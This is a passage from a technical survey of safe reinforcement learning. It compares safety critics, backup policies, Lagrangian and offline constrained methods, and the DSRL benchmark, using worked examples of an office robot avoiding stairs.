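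Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the agent's next action. An unsafe state ends the episode, so with $\gamma=1$ the score would be the probability of ever failing. SQRL's default is $\gamma=0.7$, which gives a certain failure $n$ steps ahead a score of $0.7^n$. With the default threshold of $\varepsilon=0.1$, the critic blocks an action that leads to a certain fall in six steps (0.12) but allows one that leads to a certain fall in seven (0.08). In a walking task with 500-step episodes, the critic therefore guards only against falls a few steps ahead, so keeping every score below 0.1 doesn't keep the probability of a violation during an episode below 10%.

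The estimated safe set contains every policy that never takes an action with a score of $\varepsilon$ or more. A masking projection turns any policy $\pi$ into a member of this set by deleting the high-scoring actions and rescaling the rest:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,\mathbb 1\{Q(s,a)<\varepsilon\}}{\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,\mathbb 1\{Q(s,b)<\varepsilon\}}.$$

Suppose the office robot's policy at a junction assigns probability 0.5 to driving past the stairs, 0.3 to taking the courtyard and 0.2 to waiting. If only driving past the stairs scores above the threshold, the masked policy assigns 0.6 to the courtyard and 0.4 to waiting. When actions are continuous, such as motor torques, SQRL samples several candidates and discards those that score above the threshold. If all of them do, it takes the one with the lowest score.

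The score of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, so the designer has to decide which policy's later behaviour the critic should predict. Stopping at the edge of the landing is harmless if the robot then backs away. But early in training the robot drives more or less at random, and after stopping at the edge it often ends up in the strip, so a critic trained on all past data would rate the stop itself as dangerous.

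Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this by training the critic on recent episodes of the masked policy, which also acts cautiously after the stop. However, their code draws $a'$ from the unmasked policy when it computes the right side of the Bellman equation, because a new critic wrongly rejects most safe actions. During pre-training, they also favour actions that score just below the threshold, since these best show where the critic misplaces the boundary.

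They prove that every policy during the second phase stays in the estimated safe set and has a discounted failure probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that its training data cover every state and action of the new task, and that another safe state can be reached from every safe state. It also assumes that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with probability above $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, this last assumption excludes policy C, which repeatedly takes small risks.

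The experiments do not rely on these assumptions. In a navigation task, an agent with noisy movements can cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or go the long way round. SQRL had a fall rate of 1% while learning this task. A simulated four-legged robot practised at 0.3 metres per second before learning to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster gait, and about three times as often when trained with the same algorithm without a critic. A simulated robot hand first learned to rotate a cube by a quarter turn, then by one and a half times that angle. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but the agent without a critic became better at the rotation.

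Those figures leave out failures during pre-training, which Srinivasan and colleagues report as rates instead of totals. Pre-training took 50,000 steps for navigation, 500,000 for the walking robot and a million for the hand. An episode with the hand lasts at most 100 steps, so its pre-training included at least 10,000 episodes, and each percentage point in the failure rate means at least 100 dropped cubes. The other methods went through the same pre-training, so the comparison is fair. But a designer who had to pre-train on a real hand would care about the total number of drops.

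### Handing control to a backup policy

SQRL's task policy still has to pursue reward and low risk together, because its training objective includes a penalty on the critic's score. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, give the two aims to separate policies. The task policy $\pi_{\text{task}}$ maximises reward alone, and the backup policy $\pi_{\text{rec}}$ minimises the critic's score. At each step, the task policy proposes an action $a^{\text{task}}$, and the agent executes

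$$a=\begin{cases}a^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q(s,a^{\text{task}})\le\varepsilon,\\[2pt] \text{an action from }\pi_{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The task policy has to learn the consequences of the actions it proposes. If it proposes driving past the stairs and the backup policy reverses instead, recording only the reversal teaches the task policy nothing about its proposal, and it will probably repeat it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store the proposed action with the outcome of the backup action, so the task policy learns that trying to pass the stairs results in moving backwards. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed a block-lifting task.

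The researchers first trained the critic and the backup policy on logged failures. For the navigation tasks, they placed the agent at random points and drove it into the nearest obstacle. For the two block-lifting tasks, they guided a gripper towards a red block and added noise near it, which often toppled blocks.

The table lists the number of unsafe steps in each log. The alarm range, calculated from the discount factor and threshold, is the largest number of steps ahead at which a failure that is certain to happen would trigger the switch. The last column gives the share of later violations that happened after the backup policy took control. The backup policy plans with a learned dynamics model in the simulated tasks and uses no model on the physical robot.

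| Task | Logged steps | Unsafe steps in the log | Alarm range (steps) | Violations with backup in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5 | few or no violations |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 3 | few or no violations |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 2 | 86% |
| Lifting a block | 20,000 | 363 | 6 | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 8 | 27% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 5 | 58% |
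| Physical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 5 | 0% |

The physical robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. Using only camera images, it had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles.

Thananjeyan and colleagues measure success by dividing the number of completed tasks by the number of violations, after adding one to each. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, where the comparison included SQRL, and 3 times on the physical robot, where each method had three runs. Methods with similar ratios can differ greatly in usefulness, since 100 successes with 9 violations score 10.1, while 10 successes with none score 11. But Recovery RL also succeeded at least about as often as its competitors in every simulated task except the one with the moving arm.

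The ratio also excludes the violations in the log, which for the robot arm included 649 unsafe steps before online learning began. Fewer may be enough, because Recovery RL still worked well on the block-lifting task with 1,000 logged steps instead of 20,000. If the smaller log had the same share of unsafe steps as the full one, it contained only about 18. Removing the pre-training altogether made the results much worse.

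Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, argue that Recovery RL is too cautious because its critic initially predicts the failures of an untrained task policy. They compare the critic to a learner driver who keeps driving off narrow roads and concludes that narrow roads are dangerous, although the learner could practise on them with an instructor ready to take the wheel.

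Their critic therefore predicts what happens if the backup policy takes over after the proposed action. Suppose that, once in the corridor by the stairs, an untrained task policy would enter the strip 30% of the time and the backup policy 1% of the time. With a threshold of 10% and no discounting, Recovery RL's critic would block entry to the corridor, while Zhang and colleagues' critic would allow it. They prove that, with an optimal backup policy, their rule allows every policy that the stricter rule allows. The safety of the extra freedom depends on the backup policy performing as well as the critic predicts.

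This change makes learning from a log harder. The critic now has to predict the results of the best sequence of backup actions, and errors about actions missing from the log build up along the sequence. Zhang and colleagues limit this by estimating the value of later states only from logged actions, using a regression that gives more weight to the safest ones. The backup policy may still try an action that is absent from the log, because in a state where every logged action led to failure, an untried action is more likely to be safe.

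### Overestimating risk on purpose

To guard against low scores for risky actions, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train the critic to overestimate. In each round, they choose the $Q$ that minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big],$$

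where $y$ is the usual Bellman target. The last term is ordinary regression. The first part raises the scores of actions that the current policy $\pi$ takes and lowers those of actions in the data. If $Q$ were a table, setting the derivative to zero would give

$$Q(s,a)=y+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

where $\pi_D(a\mid s)$ is the share of the data in state $s$ that used action $a$. Suppose the robot's new policy cuts the corner half the time, the data contain that action 5% of the time, and $\alpha=0.01$. A risk of 2% then becomes a score of 11%. The margin grows as the policy moves away from the data, which is where the critic is least reliable. Actions that the policy takes less often than the data get slightly lower scores, so the method overestimates risk on average over the policy's actions but not for each action.

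The agent samples actions until one scores below a threshold, which the algorithm resets in every round to

$$\varepsilon=(1-\gamma)\big(\chi-\hat V\big).$$

Here $\chi$ is the permitted failure probability per episode and $\hat V$ is the observed failure rate in the previous round. If $\hat V$ exceeds $\chi$, $\varepsilon$ is negative, so no non-negative score can pass. The agent then takes the lowest-scoring action it has sampled.

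Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit how far each update may move the policy, so that the new policy visits states similar to those in the critic's data. Their theorem bounds the new policy's failure probability, with high probability, by

$$\chi+e+\frac{\gamma\,m\sqrt{2D}}{(1-\gamma)^2}-\frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $e$ is the sampling error, $b$ is the average deliberate overestimate, $D$ is the permitted distance between successive policies, and $m$ is the largest change in the expected number of failures that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and both $D$ and $m$ at 0.01, the third term is about 14. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative here only if the overestimate is large enough to cancel most of that term.

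Across five simulated navigation, manipulation and walking tasks, the method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods. It doesn't need a separate first phase, because the critic can start untrained and learn alongside the policy, although the designer can add logged data. An untrained critic causes failures, and *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* reports quite a few early in training, even with $\chi=0$. Average failures fell below the chosen thresholds after about 500 episodes of 500 steps each.

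### Keeping a running account of the risk

A limit on each action ignores the risk that the agent has already taken. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, add up the cost during the episode. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy $\hat\pi$ that the designer has trained on logged data or in a simulator. The agent may take a proposed action only if

$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau+\gamma^t\,Q_c^{\hat\pi}(s_t,a_t)<d .$$

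The sum is the cost so far, and $Q_c^{\hat\pi}$ is a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent takes the action and then follows $\hat\pi$. If the total reaches the limit $d$, the agent follows $\hat\pi$ instead.

Suppose the office robot has a cost limit of 3 and has already spent one step in the strip. Without discounting, entering the corridor and then following the cautious controller would add at most 1.5, for a total of at most 2.5, so the robot may enter. If it had already spent two steps in the strip, the total could reach 3.5, so the controller would take over.

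The pessimism comes from a set of neural networks that predict the next state. Where their predictions disagree, SOOPER adds a penalty to the cost. It trains the task policy inside this learned model, where mistakes cause no harm, and ends a simulated episode as soon as the real robot would have to switch to $\hat\pi$. The task policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that $\hat\pi$ would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid the switch only if that lets it earn more than $\hat\pi$ would.

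At first, few policies are safe under every plausible version of the model, and the best policy may not be among them. Each real episode improves the model and reduces the penalties, so the fallback takes over less often and the estimated safe set grows. SOOPER adds a reward bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, because a policy trained only to maximize reward might never visit them. Earlier methods usually enlarged the safe set in a separate stage without reward, during which the agent could perform arbitrarily badly at its task.

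Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, and that the average shortfall in reward compared with the best safe policy tends to zero. The theorems assume that random disturbances are normally distributed, that the dynamics are smooth with known bounds, and that the model's uncertainty intervals contain the true dynamics. The strictest assumption is that the starting policy satisfies the cost limit under every initially plausible model and, with high probability, costs no more than the best safe policy from any state. The guarantee for the second phase therefore applies only if the first phase produces such a policy.

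In five simulated tasks with a mismatch between the training and test dynamics, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning, and no other method that did so earned noticeably more reward. It also stayed within the limit when it started from a policy trained on 2 million logged steps, and in a task with only small greyscale images as input. The researchers then took a policy trained in a simulator and used SOOPER to train it further on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the reward roughly doubled while the measured cost stayed within the limit. These tests measured cumulative cost, so the car may still have touched a tyre.

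### Guarantees from a known model or a known safe policy

If the designer knows the equations of motion, simulating the backup policy can replace the critic. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* starts with a small region in which a simple controller provably keeps the system safe indefinitely. The backup policy learns to reach that region quickly because the reward is $\beta^N$, with $\beta$ below 1, for a run that arrives safely after $N$ steps, and zero for a run that fails. During the task, the system simulates the frozen backup policy from the current state to find which actions keep a safe return possible.

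The backup policy needs no separate proof, because the simulation shows from which states it succeeds. A poor backup policy makes the usable region smaller but not less safe. In a lane-keeping task, a trained backup policy could return to the starting region from 33% of the test region outside it, compared with 23% for a hand-designed one. This reduced the error in the vehicle's sideways position from 0.97 to 0.53 metres.

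In the other test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop that rises above a 3-metre ceiling. The trained backup policy raised the share of relevant states with a safe return from 60% to 84%, and the position error fell from 1.34 to 0.59 metres. None of the 10,000 test episodes in either task had a violation.

When the researchers removed the safety layer from the trained quadrotor policy, no episode was safe. The task policy had learned to rely on the layer to correct its proposed actions. Adding the layer only after training kept every episode safe but made tracking 41% to 45% worse. The guarantee requires known, deterministic dynamics, so it wouldn't cover a gust of wind or a worn motor that the equations leave out.

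Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, need no model of the dynamics, but their theory applies only to finite numbers of states and actions. It assumes a known policy with an expected cost $c_0$ strictly below the limit $d$. If a new policy's pessimistic cost estimate $\bar c$ exceeds the limit, the algorithm runs the known policy for the whole episode with probability

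$$\psi=\frac{\bar c-d}{\bar c-c_0}.$$

If the limit is 2%, the safe policy has an expected cost of 0.5%, and the new policy has an expected cost of up to 5%, then $\psi$ is two thirds and the mixture's expected cost is at most 2%. As with the coin toss between the stairwell and the courtyard, the average is within the limit even though some episodes carry more risk. As the algorithm collects data, $\bar c$ approaches the true cost and good policies run more often. With high probability, every mixture used during learning meets the constraint.

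If the designer has no safe policy, the algorithm first uses an estimation phase to learn one and cautiously estimate its cost. The total violation stays below a constant, however many episodes follow. One version of the algorithm also explores before anyone has decided how to weigh several objectives, such as speed against energy use, and later computes a safe policy for any weighting without new data. The safe policy's margin is the gap between $c_0$ and $d$, and halving it quadruples the main term in the bound on lost reward.

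### When the new task makes the critic outdated

A critic is trained on the states that earlier policies visited, and its scores depend on how those policies would act afterwards. A new task can change both the states visited and the later behaviour. Suppose the office robot's critic was trained on slow deliveries, and the new reward favours speed. In the training data, the robot brakes safely two metres from the stairs at walking pace, so the critic may give the same position a low risk score at twice the speed, although the braking distance is roughly four times as long. Training pushes the task policy towards such errors, because a fast approach that the critic wrongly permits earns more reward.

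The methods differ in what they update after the task begins.

| Method | What changes during the task | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| SQRL, by Srinivasan and colleagues | The task policy; the critic stays fixed in the published fine-tuning procedure | Wrong scores persist |
| Recovery RL, by Thananjeyan and colleagues | The critic and backup policy, after every step | New violations reveal missed dangers |
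| Dead-end avoidance, by Zhang and colleagues | The task policy only | A danger missing from the log stays missing |
| Conservative critics, by Bharadhwaj and colleagues | The critic, in alternation with the policy | Early scores are poor |
| SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues | The model and cost estimates, after every episode; the fallback policy stays fixed | The model is wrong but its networks agree |
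| *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* | The task policy only | The real dynamics differ from the equations |

Updating the critic corrects underestimates of risk more readily than overestimates. If the critic underestimates an action's risk, the agent takes the action and may discover the error through an accident. If it overestimates the risk, the agent avoids the action and collects no data that could lower the estimate. Zhang and colleagues describe this second problem in Recovery RL. A method that keeps updating can therefore become more cautious after each accident without regaining the safe options it has wrongly ruled out. SOOPER's bonus for uncertain states is one remedy, since it encourages the agent to gather data near the edge of the estimated safe set.

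Freezing the critic helps the task policy learn because every correction is part of that policy's environment. If the rule for corrections keeps changing, the same proposed action can lead to different results at different times during training. Zhang and colleagues freeze both the critic and the backup policy for this reason.

The experiments only modestly support online updates. On the block-lifting task, Recovery RL lost some performance without them, but far less than without pre-training. On the walking robot, Srinivasan and colleagues found that training the critic online made falls less frequent during pre-training and raised the reward during fine-tuning, which they attribute to a less pessimistic critic. Both experiments used new tasks close to the old data, so they provide little evidence about tasks that take the agent into situations quite different from those in the data.

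Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human supervisor when the critic flags an action as unsafe but the backup policy can't prevent the failure. This would have helped with block lifting, where the critic flagged danger before 98% of the violations. On the physical robot, every violation happened while the critic still scored the task policy's action as safe, so the supervisor would not have been called.

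## Methods that pursue reward and safety together, and the shared benchmark

Methods that pursue reward and safety together subtract a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward and adjust the penalty during training until the policy appears to meet the safety limit. Researchers usually compare two-phase methods with these on the DSRL benchmark.

### The Lagrangian

Write $J_r(\pi)$ for a policy's expected total reward, $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected total cost and $d$ for the cost limit. The constrained problem is equivalent to

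$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \Big[J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)\Big].$$

If a policy breaks the limit, the inner bracket is positive and increasing $\lambda$ lowers the whole expression without bound, so the policy can't be chosen. If the policy is within the limit, $\lambda=0$ minimizes the expression, and only the reward remains.

The maximum and the minimum can change places if the designer allows random mixtures of policies and at least one policy stays strictly below the limit. For a fixed $\lambda$, the agent then has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward $r-\lambda c$. An outer loop adjusts the multiplier:

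$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta(\hat J_c-d)\},$$

where $\hat J_c$ is the estimated cost of the current policy and $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls it a learned price of constraint violation.

In the earlier two-route example, the stairwell earns 10 at a visit rate of 0.5%, the courtyard earns 6 at 0.1%, and the cap is 0.3%. If $\lambda$ is the penalty per percentage point, the routes score equally when $10-0.5\lambda=6-0.1\lambda$, which gives $\lambda=10$. The robot always takes the stairwell when $\lambda$ is below 10 and always takes the courtyard when it is above 10.

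If $\eta=10$ and the multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 1, each round on the stairwell route adds 2 to $\lambda$. After five rounds $\lambda$ reaches 11 and the robot switches to the courtyard. This lowers $\lambda$ to 9, and the robot switches back. Over many rounds the robot takes each route half the time, which is the best mixture under the cap. But the final policy takes only one of the two routes, and which one depends on when the designer stops training.

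Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, attribute such cycles to the multiplier only adding up past violations, so that it keeps rising until the cost is back under the limit. They add one term for the current violation and another for how fast the cost is changing. This damped the oscillations in their tests, where agents learned by acting in simulators. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, compare the training directions for reward and cost at each step. When the two conflict, they remove from each the part that works against the other.

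### What an error in the cost estimate does

Damping can't help if the cost estimate is wrong. Suppose the log makes the stairwell's visit rate look like 0.25% instead of 0.5%, an error of a quarter of a percentage point. Both routes then seem to be under the cap, so the multiplier falls to zero and the robot takes the stairwell on every delivery. Now suppose the stairwell estimate is right but the courtyard estimate is too high by the same amount, 0.35% instead of 0.1%. Both routes then seem to break the cap, so the multiplier rises without end and the robot stays in the post room if that is an option.

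A reward error does much less damage here. If the robot overestimates the stairwell's reward as 12, the balancing price moves from 10 to 15, but the mixture stays the same. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the same reason as the paper on policy switching, which is that cost estimates have to be accurate in absolute terms. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DSRL, attributes policies that swing between recklessness and excessive caution to this sensitivity to cost errors.

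### Four methods for logged data

Le and colleagues treat the problem as a repeated game between a policy player and a multiplier player. In each round, the policy player learns the best policy for the current multipliers from the logged data. Fitted Q-evaluation then estimates that policy's cost, and the multiplier player puts more weight on the constraints it breaks. The method stops when neither player could gain much by changing, and returns a random mixture of all the policies so far. On the frozen lake, with 5,000 logged episodes and a limit of 0.1 on falling into a hole, the mixture stayed within the limit and came close to the best possible result. In the racing game, the limits on braking and on distance from the lane centre were each set at 75% of an unconstrained agent's level. The mixture broke the braking limit in the first few rounds but later met both limits. The theory assumes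 that the logged data have good coverage. A designer who wants a single policy can pick the one in the mixture with the best estimates, but this brings back the problem of selecting a policy using estimates alone.

Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, present a method known as CPQ, which treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. A generative model of the logged actions flags those that look foreign to the log, and training pushes their estimated cost $Q_c$ above the limit. The reward estimate then ignores future reward from any action over the limit:

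$$Q_r(s,a)=r+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\mathbb 1\{Q_c(s',a')\le d\}\,Q_r(s',a')\big].$$

This resembles a shield, except that the cost estimate, the reward estimate and the policy all change together during training. Replacing a future reward with zero is a penalty only if rewards are never negative, as the paper assumes. Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots with a limit on motor torque, using logs that were half from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. CPQ earned more reward than the Lagrangian methods while staying within the limit. One of those methods used two multipliers, one for cost and one for distance from the log, which rose alternately until reward had little effect on the policy. Le and colleagues' method, adapted to continuous actions, diverged on all three robots. CPQ sometimes mistakenly flagged familiar actions, which made it more cautious than necessary.

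COptiDICE, the method of Lee and colleagues, works on the occupancy instead of the policy. It takes the linear programme for the best safe policy and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the log's occupancy $d_D$:

$$\max_{q}\ \mathbb E_{q}[r]-\alpha D_f(q\,\|\,d_D),$$

subject to the cost limit and the flow conditions. The penalty leads to a formula for the best distribution-correction weights, so what remains is one convex minimisation over the multipliers. The final policy imitates the logged actions in proportion to their weights. Because a plain cost estimate often led to violations, COptiDICE constrains an upper bound. It looks for the reweighting of the logged transitions that makes the cost as high as possible without straying more than a set distance from the log. In 10,000 small random environments with a cost limit of 0.1, this version generally met the limit even when the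 behaviour policy's own cost was 0.11, while every comparison method had severe violations. However, the bound can only reweight transitions that are in the log, so a slip that nobody recorded gets no weight however pessimistic the setting.

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a NeurIPS paper, return to the game but make each round much cheaper. "Online" refers to the optimisation algorithm, which makes a choice, sees the result and adjusts. The agent itself never acts in the environment during training. Their method, O3SRL, allows only a few values of the multiplier, usually five between 0 and 5. A bandit algorithm, which learns from repeated trials which of several options to favour, picks one, and an ordinary offline algorithm trains the policy for ten steps on the reward

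$$r'=r-\lambda\big(c-(1-\gamma)d\big).$$

The bandit then lowers that multiplier's probability in proportion to the penalised reward, because the multiplier player's objective is to minimise that reward. By Chemingui and colleagues' count, Le and colleagues' method runs offline learning twice and policy evaluation four times per round, whereas O3SRL runs offline learning once and has no separate evaluation. O3SRL still depends on value estimates from the log. The convergence proof covers the average of all the policies during training, but the experiments use only the last one, which could take either route in the office example.

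### How DSRL collects data and scores policies

DSRL contains 38 tasks in three simulators. Twenty-one are in Safety-Gymnasium, where simple robots navigate around hazards or legged robots keep to a speed limit. Eight are in Bullet-Safety-Gym, where balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots run or circle within boundaries. The other nine are driving tasks in MetaDrive.

To make the datasets, Liu and colleagues trained several safe reinforcement learning algorithms in the simulators under a range of cost limits and recorded their episodes. They then thinned out episodes with similar total reward and cost, leaving more than 75,000. The datasets therefore contain many unsafe episodes as well as safe ones, unlike a log from a cautious controller that rarely came near danger. Optional filters make the data worse, for instance by removing episodes with high reward and low cost. In the Bullet tasks,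 removing these episodes usually led to policies with higher reward and higher cost.

The scores are

$$\text{reward score}=\frac{R_\pi-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}},\qquad \text{cost score}=\frac{C_\pi}{d},$$

where $R_\pi$ and $C_\pi$ are the policy's average total reward and cost per episode, and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest total rewards observed for the task. A policy counts as safe if its cost score is at most 1.

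The original study used limits of 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere. For each limit, it trained every method with three random seeds and ran each policy for 20 episodes, then averaged the results across episodes, seeds and limits. A method with cost scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.7 at the three limits would average 0.9 and count as safe, although it exceeded the third limit. A limit of 20 also permits 20 unsafe steps per episode if each costs 1. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) notes that the benchmark doesn't test whether each state is safe, although the paper's own method uses that information in training.

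### How often the methods broke the limit

The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's cost score was above 1. The first column covers Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet, and the second covers Bullet alone. BEAR-Lag and BCQ-Lag add a multiplier to two offline algorithms that keep the policy close to the logged actions. The last row is a simple baseline that imitates only the logged episodes within the cost limit.

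| Method | Original study, 29 tasks, three limits averaged | Chemingui and colleagues, 8 tasks, limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| BEAR-Lag | 24 | 7 |
| BCQ-Lag | 22 | not tested |
| COptiDICE | 21 | 7 |
| CPQ | 18 | 3 |
| O3SRL | not yet published | 0 |
| Imitating safe episodes | 6 | 7 |

In the original study, imitation exceeded the cost limit far less often than any of the four optimising methods. In Safety-Gymnasium, its average reward score was 0.34, compared with 0.27 for CPQ. COptiDICE scored 0.37, but its average cost was 2.65 times the limit.

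CPQ sometimes far exceeded the cost limit and sometimes stayed within it but earned very little reward. In a task where a car has to press buttons, its cost was 12.5 times the limit. In MetaDrive, its average cost score was 0.06 and its average reward score was −0.06, which means it earned less than the worst reward on record. In the 2025 paper, CPQ was safe on five tasks, but its reward score was 0.03 or lower on three of them.

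O3SRL's clean record on average cost is the best evidence that a single-optimisation method can meet strict limits, but at least one of its policies exceeded the limit. On the task where a drone flies fast between boundaries, the mean cost score over three seeds was 0.68, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs can't be negative, the three scores must have been close to 0, 0 and 2, so one policy had about twice the permitted cost. On seven further Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 10, O3SRL exceeded the limit once, with a score of 1.31.

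Chemingui and colleagues also tried fixed multipliers on a task where a drone flies in circles, with a cost limit of 40. Moving from the third to the fourth of five settings cut the cost score from 1.88 to 0.08 and the reward score from 0.82 to 0.52, a jump like the one between the two office routes. O3SRL reached a reward score of 0.65 at a cost score of 0.85. However, O3SRL needs a suitable maximum multiplier. With a cost limit of 5 on the same task, a maximum of 2 led to 13 times the permitted cost, while a maximum of 10 removed the violations but reduced the reward score from 0.49 to 0.37. The researchers learned this by running the policies, which a designer with only a log can't do.

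### Why scores from different papers are hard to compare

The same behaviour can count as safe under one cost limit and unsafe under another, as COptiDICE's results on the eight Bullet tasks illustrate. From each score at a limit of 5, we can calculate the average score that a policy with the same cost would have received at the original limits of 10, 20 and 40.

| Task | Cost score at a limit of 5 | Same cost at the original limits | Score in the original study |
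|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 10.83 | 3.16 | 3.52 |
| Car, run | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Drone, run | 15.02 | 4.38 | 4.15 |
| Four-legged robot, run | 3.26 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Ball, circle | 9.41 | 2.74 | 2.61 |
| Car, circle | 10.82 | 3.16 | 3.14 |
| Drone, circle | 3.68 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Four-legged robot, circle | 17.40 | 5.08 | 5.04 |

The values in the last two columns are nearly the same, and the reward scores in the two papers differ by at most 0.06, so COptiDICE apparently learned much the same policy whatever limit it was given. On the running task with the four-legged robot, that behaviour is within the limit used in one paper but exceeds the other paper's limit threefold.

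The choice of tasks matters too. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on all 38 tasks, while Chemingui and colleagues use eight for their main comparison. In the original study, CPQ broke the limit on 14 of 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks but on only 4 of 8 Bullet tasks. The circling tasks are almost identical in the two simulators, but Liu and colleagues suspect that the shorter episodes in Bullet make its versions easier.

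Papers that use the same tasks and limits may still report results from different experiments. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes some comparison scores from DSRL's implementation and others from the methods' official code. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) retrained one earlier method, LSPC, because its usual training procedure had access to the simulator. It scored LSPC's final policy instead, as it did for the other methods.

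All these final scores come from running the policy in the simulator, so they measure how well a method did but don't show whether its designer could have predicted this from the log. Twenty episodes are also few for detecting a rare accident. If a policy completes all 20 without a violation, the failure-free bound still allows a violation probability of up to 14%.

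## Learning safety first and reward second from one dataset

The methods in the previous section train the policy, the cost estimate and a penalty together. Training on a fixed dataset can also be split into two phases. Some methods first estimate the feasible region, the set of states from which some policy can avoid unsafe states indefinitely, and then optimize reward within it. Others first learn low-cost behaviour and then improve its reward.

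### Aiming for zero violations

Suppose the office robot is one metre from the stairs and needs two metres to stop. It is still on safe floor, but every policy now takes it into the strip, so its state is infeasible. Methods based on the feasible region are meant to keep the robot out of such states so that it never enters the strip.

A target of zero is stricter than a small visit rate. Policies A, B and C from the first section each met at least one of the caps, but none meets this target. At zero, limiting the visit rate and limiting the episode violation probability become the same condition, because a policy that spends no time in the strip never enters it. There is no risk budget to share between places, so the best policy no longer has to choose at random between the stairwell and the courtyard.

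The drawback is that any unavoidable risk makes a state infeasible. If the smooth floor near the stairs causes a slip in 0.01% of passes however carefully the robot drives, the whole corridor is infeasible, while a visit-rate cap of 0.3% would allow it. Most methods avoid this problem by assuming that each action has only one possible outcome. *EpiFlow* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) explains that a log records only one successor state for each step, so it can't show the worst that could have happened.

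### Finding the region from logged actions

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called FISOR in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*. As *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* describes it, FISOR gives every safe state a hazard score $h(s)=-1$ and every unsafe state a score of 25. The value of a state is the worst score that the agent will meet if it acts as safely as possible:

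$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\max_{t\ge 0} h(s_t).$$

A state is feasible if this value is at most zero. The value is a maximum rather than a sum, so ten steps in the strip count no more than one step does.

To learn the value from single transitions, FISOR uses the target

$$Q_h(s,a)=h(s)+\gamma\,\max\big\{0,\ V_h(s')-h(s)\big\}.$$

Discounting reduces the weight of distant violations. If every action leads to a violation in exactly $n$ steps, the value is $26\gamma^n-1$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this value is positive, and the state therefore counts as infeasible, when the violation is up to 324 steps away. If unsafe states scored 1 instead of 25, the limit would be only 68 steps.

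In principle, $V_h(s')$ is the lowest $Q_h$ over all actions in $s'$. A search over all actions would favour untried ones whose hazard the network happens to underestimate. FISOR therefore uses only logged actions and fits $V_h$ by minimising

$$\mathbb E_{D}\Big[\big|\omega-\mathbb 1\{Q_h(s,a)>V_h(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q_h(s,a)-V_h(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

With $\omega=0.9$, a logged action that is safer than the current estimate shifts it nine times as strongly as an equally distant action that is more dangerous. The estimate therefore ends up near the safest logged actions.

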